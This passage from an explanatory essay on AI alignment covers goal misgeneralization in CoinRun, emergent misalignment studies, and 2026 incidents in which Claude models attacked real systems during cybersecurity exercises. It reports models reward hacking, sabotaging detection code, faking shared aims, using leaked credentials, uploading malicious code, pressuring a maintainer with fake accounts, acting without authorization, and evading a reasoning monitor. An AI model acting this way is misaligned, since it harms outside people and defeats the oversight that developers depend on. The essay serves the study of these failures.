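| Standard agent | 59.1% |
| Agent that maximizes the average of two candidate rewards | 65.4% |
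| Agent retrained on the candidate a person chose | 71.7% |

The standard agent got most of the coins because they lay in its path. In one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it. Its lead of 3.6 points may come entirely from dying less often. The last two agents used a proprietary method from the company Aligned AI. The method compared images from the old and new levels and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right end. The developers then needed only one yes-or-no answer from a person to choose between them. The agents trained on new levels with the chosen reward, so some of the improvement may come from the extra practice.

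Changing the training levels also works. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of them, the agent went for the coin much more often. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, agents trained with coins placed throughout the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. The reward function was the same in every case, but in the original levels the coin was always at the end, so the agent was never rewarded for pursuing one and not the other.

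It isn't always obvious which wrong goal an agent will learn. In another game, the agent earned reward for opening chests with keys and trained where chests were plentiful. When keys were plentiful instead, it went out of its way to collect all of them, although half were useless. In a maze, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line preferred a yellow gem to a red line in 89% of 102 cases, so color mattered more than shape. Brown and Young's agents mostly had the opposite preference.

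A low score doesn't prove that an agent has the wrong goal, because the agent may just be incompetent. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) therefore also scores agents on the suspected wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues propose a more general test, which compares how well a goal-seeking agent and a fixed routine explain the observed path. In a small grid world, the test gave a path to the goal's old location a probability above 99.9% of coming from a goal-seeking agent, and gave the path of an agent that got stuck a probability of 7%. The test requires assumptions about which goals are plausible and how an agent would pursue them, as expected from Armstrong and Mindermann's result.

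### A wrong goal without a faulty evaluator

The CoinRun agent had a value function but used it only during training. Afterwards, the policy chose every move by itself. Langosco and colleagues examined the value function separately and found that it gave much higher values at the end of a level than elsewhere, whether or not a coin was visible. They then made the end wall permeable. The value function gave its highest values just before the wall, but the agent went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall. The policy had learned to go right, even though the value function had learned to favor being at the wall.

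We can apply the repair test from the example of moves A and B to CoinRun. Giving the finished agent a perfect value function would change nothing, because the policy doesn't use it. Training with one would probably not have helped either, because the coin was always next to the wall in the training levels, so going right earned as much reward as seeking the coin. The failure therefore doesn't come from an evaluator, if that means a component that scores situations.

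It is still an error of evaluation in a wider sense, because the agent's skill at jumping over obstacles carried over to the new levels but its choice of destination went wrong. Speaking of such an agent's preferences can also be useful. Brown and Young gave each object a single score and used the scores to predict which of two objects an agent would reach more often. The predictions were right for 90% of the pairs they had held back, although the agents were never trained to choose between those objects. The four-step argument depends on this wider sense of evaluation. A very capable agent's worst errors may well concern what it pursues, but in an agent like this one they aren't in a part that could be removed and replaced.

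Another possible explanation for the CoinRun result, which Langosco and colleagues mention, is that the agent did not recognize the coin in an unfamiliar place. If so, its perception could be at fault rather than its goal. Researchers could check whether they can still decode the coin's location from the network's activations when the agent runs past it.

### Values that depend on the world model

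In 2020 the researcher John Wentworth described a more general version of this difficulty, the pointers problem. People mostly care about things they infer, such as whether a friend is happy, and not about what they directly see and hear. Formally, an agent with world model $M$ picks the action $a$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_M\left[u(z)\,|\,a\right]$$

where $u$ assigns values and $z$ stands for things that the model infers. The values have meaning only through the model's concepts. If another agent's model has no matching concept, copying $u$ into that agent won't make it want the same thing.

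Suppose a hospital's planning system values cured patients and nothing else, but its world model treats every discharged patient as cured.

| Plan | Cured | Discharged | Cures the model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat patients fully | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Discharge everyone now | 2 | 10 | 10 |

The system discharges everyone, as it would if it valued discharges. Correcting its concept of recovery would help, but replacing its values wouldn't, because they are already right. Evidence that discharged patients are still ill can distinguish this system from one that values discharges, because only the system with the mistaken concept would change its plan.

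Yudkowsky regards this as a basic obstacle to training. He argues that developers can reward a system based on what it senses, but don't know how to make it care about particular things in the world behind its senses. Byrnes points out that an agent can learn to value only concepts already in its world model, which has almost none early in training. Rewards can also attach to the wrong concept. If Tessa punches someone who mistakes her for her twin Jessa, the victim becomes wary of Jessa. The pain signal is correct, but the victim learns the wrong value from it because of a false belief about who threw the punch.

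Better knowledge can also make an agent's goal unclear. Byrnes imagines an AGI whose goal is to do what its human supervisor wants. At first it models the supervisor as a single rational agent, and the goal is clear. Later it learns that people have contradictory wishes that change with the context, and it is no longer obvious what the goal refers to. He calls this an ontological crisis. The learning that improves prediction can thus damage evaluation, so it is hard to assign the resulting error to one part of the agent.

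### Agents that want reward or high scores

The researcher Alex Turner objected in 2022 to the assumption that a trained agent's goal is its reward. In reinforcement learning, reward strengthens the computations that came before it. An agent that never tampered with its reward in training was never reinforced for doing so, and it may not have tampering as a goal. The CoinRun agent fits Turner's account, since it learned to seek neither reward nor the coin. If Turner is right, an agent doesn't simply adopt its reward as its standard of success, so a perfect reward might be neither necessary nor sufficient for good goals.

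Byrnes largely agrees. He says that he doesn't want to take cocaine now, and that any theory of reinforcement learning that predicts otherwise must be wrong. But he also sees human culture drifting toward things that trigger innate drives more directly, such as social media and fentanyl. He adds a dilemma for anyone who wants a value function to match the reward perfectly. A value function that did would rate a plan to seize control of the reward very highly, and one that didn't would be misaligned by definition. He concludes that developers should judge each change to the value function by whether it brings the agent closer to what they intended, even if it makes the value function's reward predictions worse.

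Turner also argued against building agents that aim to maximize an evaluator's score. Such an agent has a reason to look for plans that fool the evaluator, and no realistic evaluator can reliably judge every plan an intelligent agent could think of. Turner contrasts a child who values working hard with one who wants an imagined version of his mother to rate his behavior highly, and only the second child has a use for tricks that raise the rating.

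Byrnes's model suggests a partial answer, because its agent relies on an evaluator without having a high score as its goal. The value function also rates any plan to exploit its own errors, and may rate that plan badly. This removes a motive for seeking out errors, but choosing among many plans by their ratings still favors overrated ones. Turner's alternative is an agent whose values also influence which plans it considers, much as a policy prior does in MuZero's search.

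## Misalignment that starts in prediction

In the four-step argument, prediction is the part of an agent that experience corrects. Language models complicate this. A base model learns only to predict text, and much of that text records what particular people and fictional characters say. A model that predicts a con artist's next line well can also write that line. If training changes which character the model predicts, its behavior can get worse even if no evaluator ever scored the bad behavior highly.

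### Insecure code and a change of character

Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues showed in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) how far such a change can spread. Without using any reward, they trained GPT-4o to imitate 6,000 answers that contained only code, in which an assistant included security flaws and didn't tell the user. Afterwards the model sometimes gave dangerous advice or said that AI should enslave humans, in reply to questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of such questions, it gave answers like these about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did.

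In a control experiment, the users in the training examples asked for insecure code because they needed it for a class on computer security. The model learned to write the same flawed code but didn't become misaligned elsewhere, so the code can't be the whole cause of the misalignment. The likely difference is what the code implies about whoever wrote it.

Bayes' rule gives a simple picture of how this could work. Suppose the model starts out thinking that the assistant in a conversation is a thousand times more likely to be honest than malicious, and that a malicious assistant is ten times as likely to slip a flaw into someone's code:

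$$\frac{P(\text{malicious}\,|\,\text{data})}{P(\text{honest}\,|\,\text{data})} = \frac{1}{1000}\times 10^{n}$$

After three examples ($n = 3$) the odds are even, and after five they are 100 to 1 in favor of malice. If the user asked for the flaw, both characters would supply it, so the examples wouldn't change the odds. Real training doesn't follow this formula closely. By the formula, 6,000 examples should have made malice practically certain, but the model still behaved well most of the time, presumably because it learned to write flawed code partly as a habit specific to programming.

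In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the character inside GPT-4o by comparing the model's internal features before and after such training. One feature that grew stronger was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Turning it up made the original model misaligned, and turning it down made the misaligned model behave better. This intervention is better evidence than the control experiment because it changes the suspected cause directly. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behavior.

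The OpenAI researchers also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, by rewarding a model for wrong answers. A bad reward can therefore start the process, but it isn't necessary, because the imitation experiments involved no faulty reward model or value function. The character that the model predicts still has bad aims, so this is an error of evaluation in the wide sense that applied to the CoinRun agent.

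### Learning from text about AI

A model can also learn expectations about itself from its training documents. In 2025 Nathan Hu and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trained models on invented documents about Claude. Some documents claimed that Claude often exploits flaws in its reward, and others claimed that it never does. The documents discussed the behavior but gave no examples to imitate. Models trained on the first kind became more likely to flatter users and exploit rewards. Further training of the kind companies give their products removed the most severe behavior.

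Cameron Tice and colleagues tested the same idea from the start of training in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text that differed in how it portrayed AI. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models choose misaligned actions more often, while extra documents about AI behaving well reduced that rate from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these differences but didn't eliminate them.

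Both experiments show that a developer can change a model's conduct through its predictions alone. They do not show how much of a commercial model's behavior comes from science fiction or essays about AI risk, because the researchers added far more text on the subject than training data normally contains. A text that warns about harmful AI might contribute slightly to harmful behavior if a model treats the warning as a description of how AI systems act.

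### Reward hacking that spread to other misconduct

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025 by Monte MacDiarmid, Benjamin Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a case involving both reward and prediction. The researchers first gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making a test program stop early and report success. They then applied reinforcement learning on real training tasks where such cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, as one would expect when the evaluator is faulty.

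At about the time the model learned to cheat, it also got worse on tests unrelated to passing programming tasks, behaving in ways that had never earned it any reward. It pretended to share its developers' aims and cooperated with people who had malicious plans. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of cases.

They then changed one line of the training prompt to present cheating as acceptable. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but its misconduct in the other tests fell by 75% to 90%. The reward and the cheating were the same in both runs, so neither can explain the difference. Cheating against instructions is evidence that the model is the kind of assistant that betrays people, while cheating with permission is not, much like writing insecure code for a class. The flawed reward taught the model to cheat,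 and associations from its earlier reading seem to have led it to misbehave in other situations.

Ordinary safety training only partly fixed the problem. When the training examples looked like chats, the model became well behaved in chats but stayed misaligned on agentic tasks. A developer who tested it only by asking questions would have missed most of the problem.

### A predictor without goals

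If harmful behavior comes from having goals, one remedy is to build a system that only predicts. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose this in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Their "Scientist AI" would have two parts. One is a world model that proposes theories to explain the available data and gives each theory a probability. The other answers questions by averaging over the theories:

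$$P(\text{answer}\,|\,\text{data}) = \sum_{\text{theories}} P(\text{answer}\,|\,\text{theory})\,P(\text{theory}\,|\,\text{data})$$

Such a system could check the actions of a less trustworthy agent. Suppose an agent wants to make a change to a power grid. A theory with a probability of 90% implies a 0.1% chance of a blackout, and a rival theory with a probability of 10% implies a 40% chance. The weighted average is about 4.1%, so a guardrail that blocks anything above 1% would block the change. If the system used only the most likely theory, the guardrail would allow it.

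The proposal still requires evaluation, because someone has to define harm and choose the threshold. The pointers problem applies to the definition, since "harm" has to match a concept in the system's world model. Under the proposal, people make both choices, so the choices are easier to inspect than they would be in a trained value function. A user could also turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would most probably achieve some goal and then taking that action.

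#### Forecasts that influence what they forecast

Even a system that only predicts can affect the world if people read its predictions. Suppose its forecast of a bank run becomes public. Forecasts of 10% and 99% could both be exactly right, because most depositors would stay calm after seeing the first, making a run 10% likely, but would panic after seeing the second, making a run 99% likely.

A common penalty for forecasts is the squared difference from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. For an accurate forecast $p$, the average penalty is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.09 for the calm forecast and 0.0099 for the alarming one. If training lets the system's forecasts affect the outcomes that determine its penalty, training favors the forecast that causes the run, because the run makes the outcome easier to predict. This can happen even if the system has no goal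 of harming banks. It is also hard to blame on a badly chosen reward, because the accuracy score measures exactly what the designers wanted, which is correct predictions.

Stuart Armstrong suggested a way around this in 2017. The designers ask the system to predict what would happen if nobody read its forecast, and they score it only when they actually hide the forecast. Influencing readers then can't improve the score. But when people do read the forecast, what happens may differ from what it describes, because it assumes nobody read it. The designers also have to hide some useful forecasts.

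#### Predicting a harmful agent

The other main objection is that a text predictor may reproduce the agents that wrote its training text, as the insecure-code experiments suggest. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) describes a subtler version. Suppose someone asks a very good predictor to write a research paper from ten years in the future. If it predicts that AI systems will write most papers by then, it will produce what such a system would write. If it also predicts that some of those systems will be deceptive, it may produce a deceptive paper as an accurate prediction.

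Bengio and colleagues want their system to explain text instead of continuing it. The system would treat a sentence as evidence that someone wrote it, and would infer whether the author was sincere, mistaken or lying. It could explain a lie by the liar's reason for telling it, and so predict the lie without repeating it as its own answer. This answers the objection in principle, but the system would have to keep "someone said this" separate from "this is true" for every question. There is less data for training it to answer what is true, because the truth about a hard question is often unavailable.

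### Real systems mistaken for a simulation

An agent's goals may also distort its predictions. Some evidence came on July 30, 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations during cybersecurity exercises. In each exercise, the model had to find a hidden piece of information, called the flag, in a practice network. The model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access.

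Anthropic at first thought that Claude had attacked real targets because it mistook them for part of the exercise. That would make the incidents mostly failures of prediction. In September, Anthropic revised this view and added a fourth incident. It said it should not have relied on Claude's statements to make such strong claims about what Claude believed. It now described two faults: biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence in ways that justify what it is doing, and recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when that could cause harm.

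In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository and then used leaked credentials to enter a company's database. In its written reasoning, it usually called the internet a simulation. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident by itself, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labeled only about 1% of the evidence as real in its reasoning.

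The comparison exaggerates the bias somewhat, because the copies hadn't read the prompt's false statement about internet access. A model that trusts the prompt should start out skeptical, but enough evidence should change its mind. Suppose the odds start at 99 to 1 that the internet is simulated, and each observation is three times as likely if the internet is real. Five independent observations raise the probability that it is real to 71%, and ten raise it to 99.8%. The observations may not be independent, since a very good simulation would produce them all, but Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether it was in a simulation.

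#### Changing the evidence

Anthropic tested whether the stated belief was driving the behavior by replaying parts of the incident with the same task but altered evidence, so that the model's beliefs changed separately from its goals. Adding signs of a real system just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%.

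A single false belief can't explain this result, because the model's actions stayed the same when its stated belief changed. But when the researchers added a line that made it unmistakable that the machine was on the public internet, the model never continued with the original plan. In 22% of those replays, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

A small calculation shows how belief and evaluation could combine here. Let $p$ be the probability that the target is real, $h$ the weight the agent gives to the harm in that case, and $g$ the value it puts on finishing the task. It goes ahead if

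$$g > p\,h$$

An agent that continues when $p$ is one half and stops when $p$ is 1 must weigh the harm at between one and two times the value of the flag, which is far too little for an attack on a stranger's systems. If the harm counted a thousand times as much as the flag, the agent should stop as soon as $p$ exceeds 0.1%. In one exchange, Mythos 5 put $p$ at 5%, fifty times that threshold.

When the questioner asked why it was proceeding anyway, the model lowered its estimate to 1–2% or less instead of reconsidering the action. In 56% of the cases where it had admitted some chance of harm, the question led it to say its surroundings were certainly simulated. It stopped or reduced its actions in only 7% of them.

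If an agent's estimate of what is real depends on which answer would let it finish the task, the error is hard to classify as one of either prediction or evaluation. A correct world model stays the same when the reward changes, but this estimate would not, so the agent's prediction has become partly evaluative. Giving the agent more facts may not help much, because its goal affects how it interprets them.

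The model may also not have answered honestly about what it believed. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when told that nobody would read them, compared with 13% otherwise. Tools that translate a network's activity into words found signs that the model considered the situation real in 19% of the steps where its written reasoning referred to a simulation. Anthropic regards this finding as weak evidence because the tools sometimes produce false descriptions.

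#### The pull of earlier steps

Mythos 5 also seems to have continued partly because it had already been doing so. The researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Without the reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it read, but in only 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder.

Anthropic calls this a momentum effect. It could come from a goal the model keeps returning to, but it could also come from prediction. Language models learn to continue text consistently, and the most natural continuation of a long record of break-in attempts is another attempt. If so, the model is predicting its own character from its transcript, and each new attempt adds evidence for that character. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving the model an equally long record of harmful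 steps that don't help with its task and checking whether it continues those too.

#### Two models with different mistakes

Replays of two other incidents gave different results:

| Model | What it said about its target | Change in the replay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal research model | Part of a replica of the internet | Statement in its own reasoning that the target was real | Stopped in 100% of replays, up from 5.5% |
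| Claude Opus 4.7 | Real, but part of the exercise | Record showing a business several years old | Acted against the target in 67%, down from 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Real, but part of the exercise | Notice that access was not permitted | Acted against the target in 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Real, but part of the exercise | Prohibition in the user's message | Never acted against the target |

The research model is the closest example of a failure of prediction. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and reached the wrong conclusion, and it did the same in 75% of replays. Once it accepted that a company was real, it left the company alone. But the task also influenced its judgment. When the researchers showed it only unmistakable evidence that its surroundings were real, it attacked nothing, but it always began looking for another target that might be simulated. When they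 let it give up without a penalty, it gave up in every replay that started after its original target had disappeared.

Opus 4.7 was right that the company was real, but it made a factual mistake in believing that it had permission to attack. In the replays, its reasoning raised authorization only 1.5% of the time. When asked who had given permission, it conceded every time that nobody had. It had the knowledge to correct its mistake but didn't use it until asked. The agents that rarely consulted a perfect simulator had a similar problem.

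### Replaying the British incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident in July 2026. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge, a model took unauthorized action against real people or organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those 10 runs to Mythos 5. In the worst of the nine, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), published on October 23, reports that the incident caused no real-world harm.

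This time the testers had deliberately left internet access on and had not told the model to stay away from outsiders. In some runs, a faulty prompt from the testers also led the model to predict, wrongly, that it could not solve the challenge within the rules. This may have pushed the model toward forbidden routes, but UK AISI notes that it also took such routes when it had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly.

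Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the worst run with simulated responses. A model on a long task can't keep everything in view, so the system regularly replaces the record of its work with a summary. Just before the attack, the researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and that the model was on the real internet. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns or asked it about the situation.

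After about four edits on average, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it attacked in every observed replay, even with all 16 edits. With an added section that explicitly told it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays.

The information about the victim thus changed the model's answers but not its actions, while a prohibition changed its actions in most cases. The model may give a lot of weight to instructions and too little to harm, which would be a fault of evaluation. But the prohibition also implied that an attack would no longer count as solving the challenge, and it may have worked for that reason instead.

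#### Whether the model believed what it read

The experiment changes the model's beliefs only if the model accepts the edits. Some edits contradicted other parts of the summary, and Mythos 5 noticed the contradiction in at least one replay. Its answers to direct questions suggest that it accepted the new information, but a model may use different information when answering a question than when working on a task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to questions. The chat-style safety training in MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment had this weakness.

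The results also depend on how the question is worded. Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models, including Mythos 5, showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

The results seem to conflict with the earlier replays, in which one plain statement about the public internet always stopped Mythos 5's original plan. Timing may explain the difference. In the replays, the statement was in the latest output the model had read, and the replay lasted five turns. The edits to the summary were followed by as many as 50 turns of the model's own activity, and even a direct reminder lost much of its effect after three turns. No one has yet tested the same statement in both positions in the same incident.

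Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the reasons models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 often pointed to a file of instructions for AI coding assistants in the project and inferred that an AI was running the project. Many human programmers keep such files, so the file is weak evidence of an AI maintainer. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid reasons, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, whereas random mistakes would have supported both conclusions. Mythos 5 gave more of these reasons than less capable models from the same company, so a lack of ability is unlikely to explain them.

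False reasons can also mislead an evaluator outside the agent. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads models' reasoning after the fact and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 package incident, because the reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated.

### Newer models and tests they recognize

To see how common this behavior is, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated scenarios and measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

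| Model | Attempted delivery |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The low figures for the newest Claude models could mean that their evaluation has improved, or that they are better at predicting what kind of situation they are in. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, whereas the newer Claude models did so much more often. A model that behaves well because it expects to be watched might behave badly when it sees no sign of a test. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they can't tell how much of the improvement comes from each cause.

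GPT-6 Astra said in 89% of runs that the responses it received were fabricated. Because it correctly suspected a simulation, its attacks are weaker evidence about what it would do to a real target, but they still broke the rules of the exercise.

Anthropic is more inclined to credit training. In its own simulated version of the incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 about 30%, always after describing their surroundings as simulated. Adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning also reduced biased reasoning on a separate test. This is direct evidence that training can help, but it doesn't show that training explains the whole difference between models.

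The company also looked for the origin of the bias and found no single cause. Biased reasoning appeared during reinforcement learning, but it didn't become more frequent as training went on, which it should have if the rewards had directly encouraged it. Reward could still have contributed indirectly, by making models more determined to finish their tasks.
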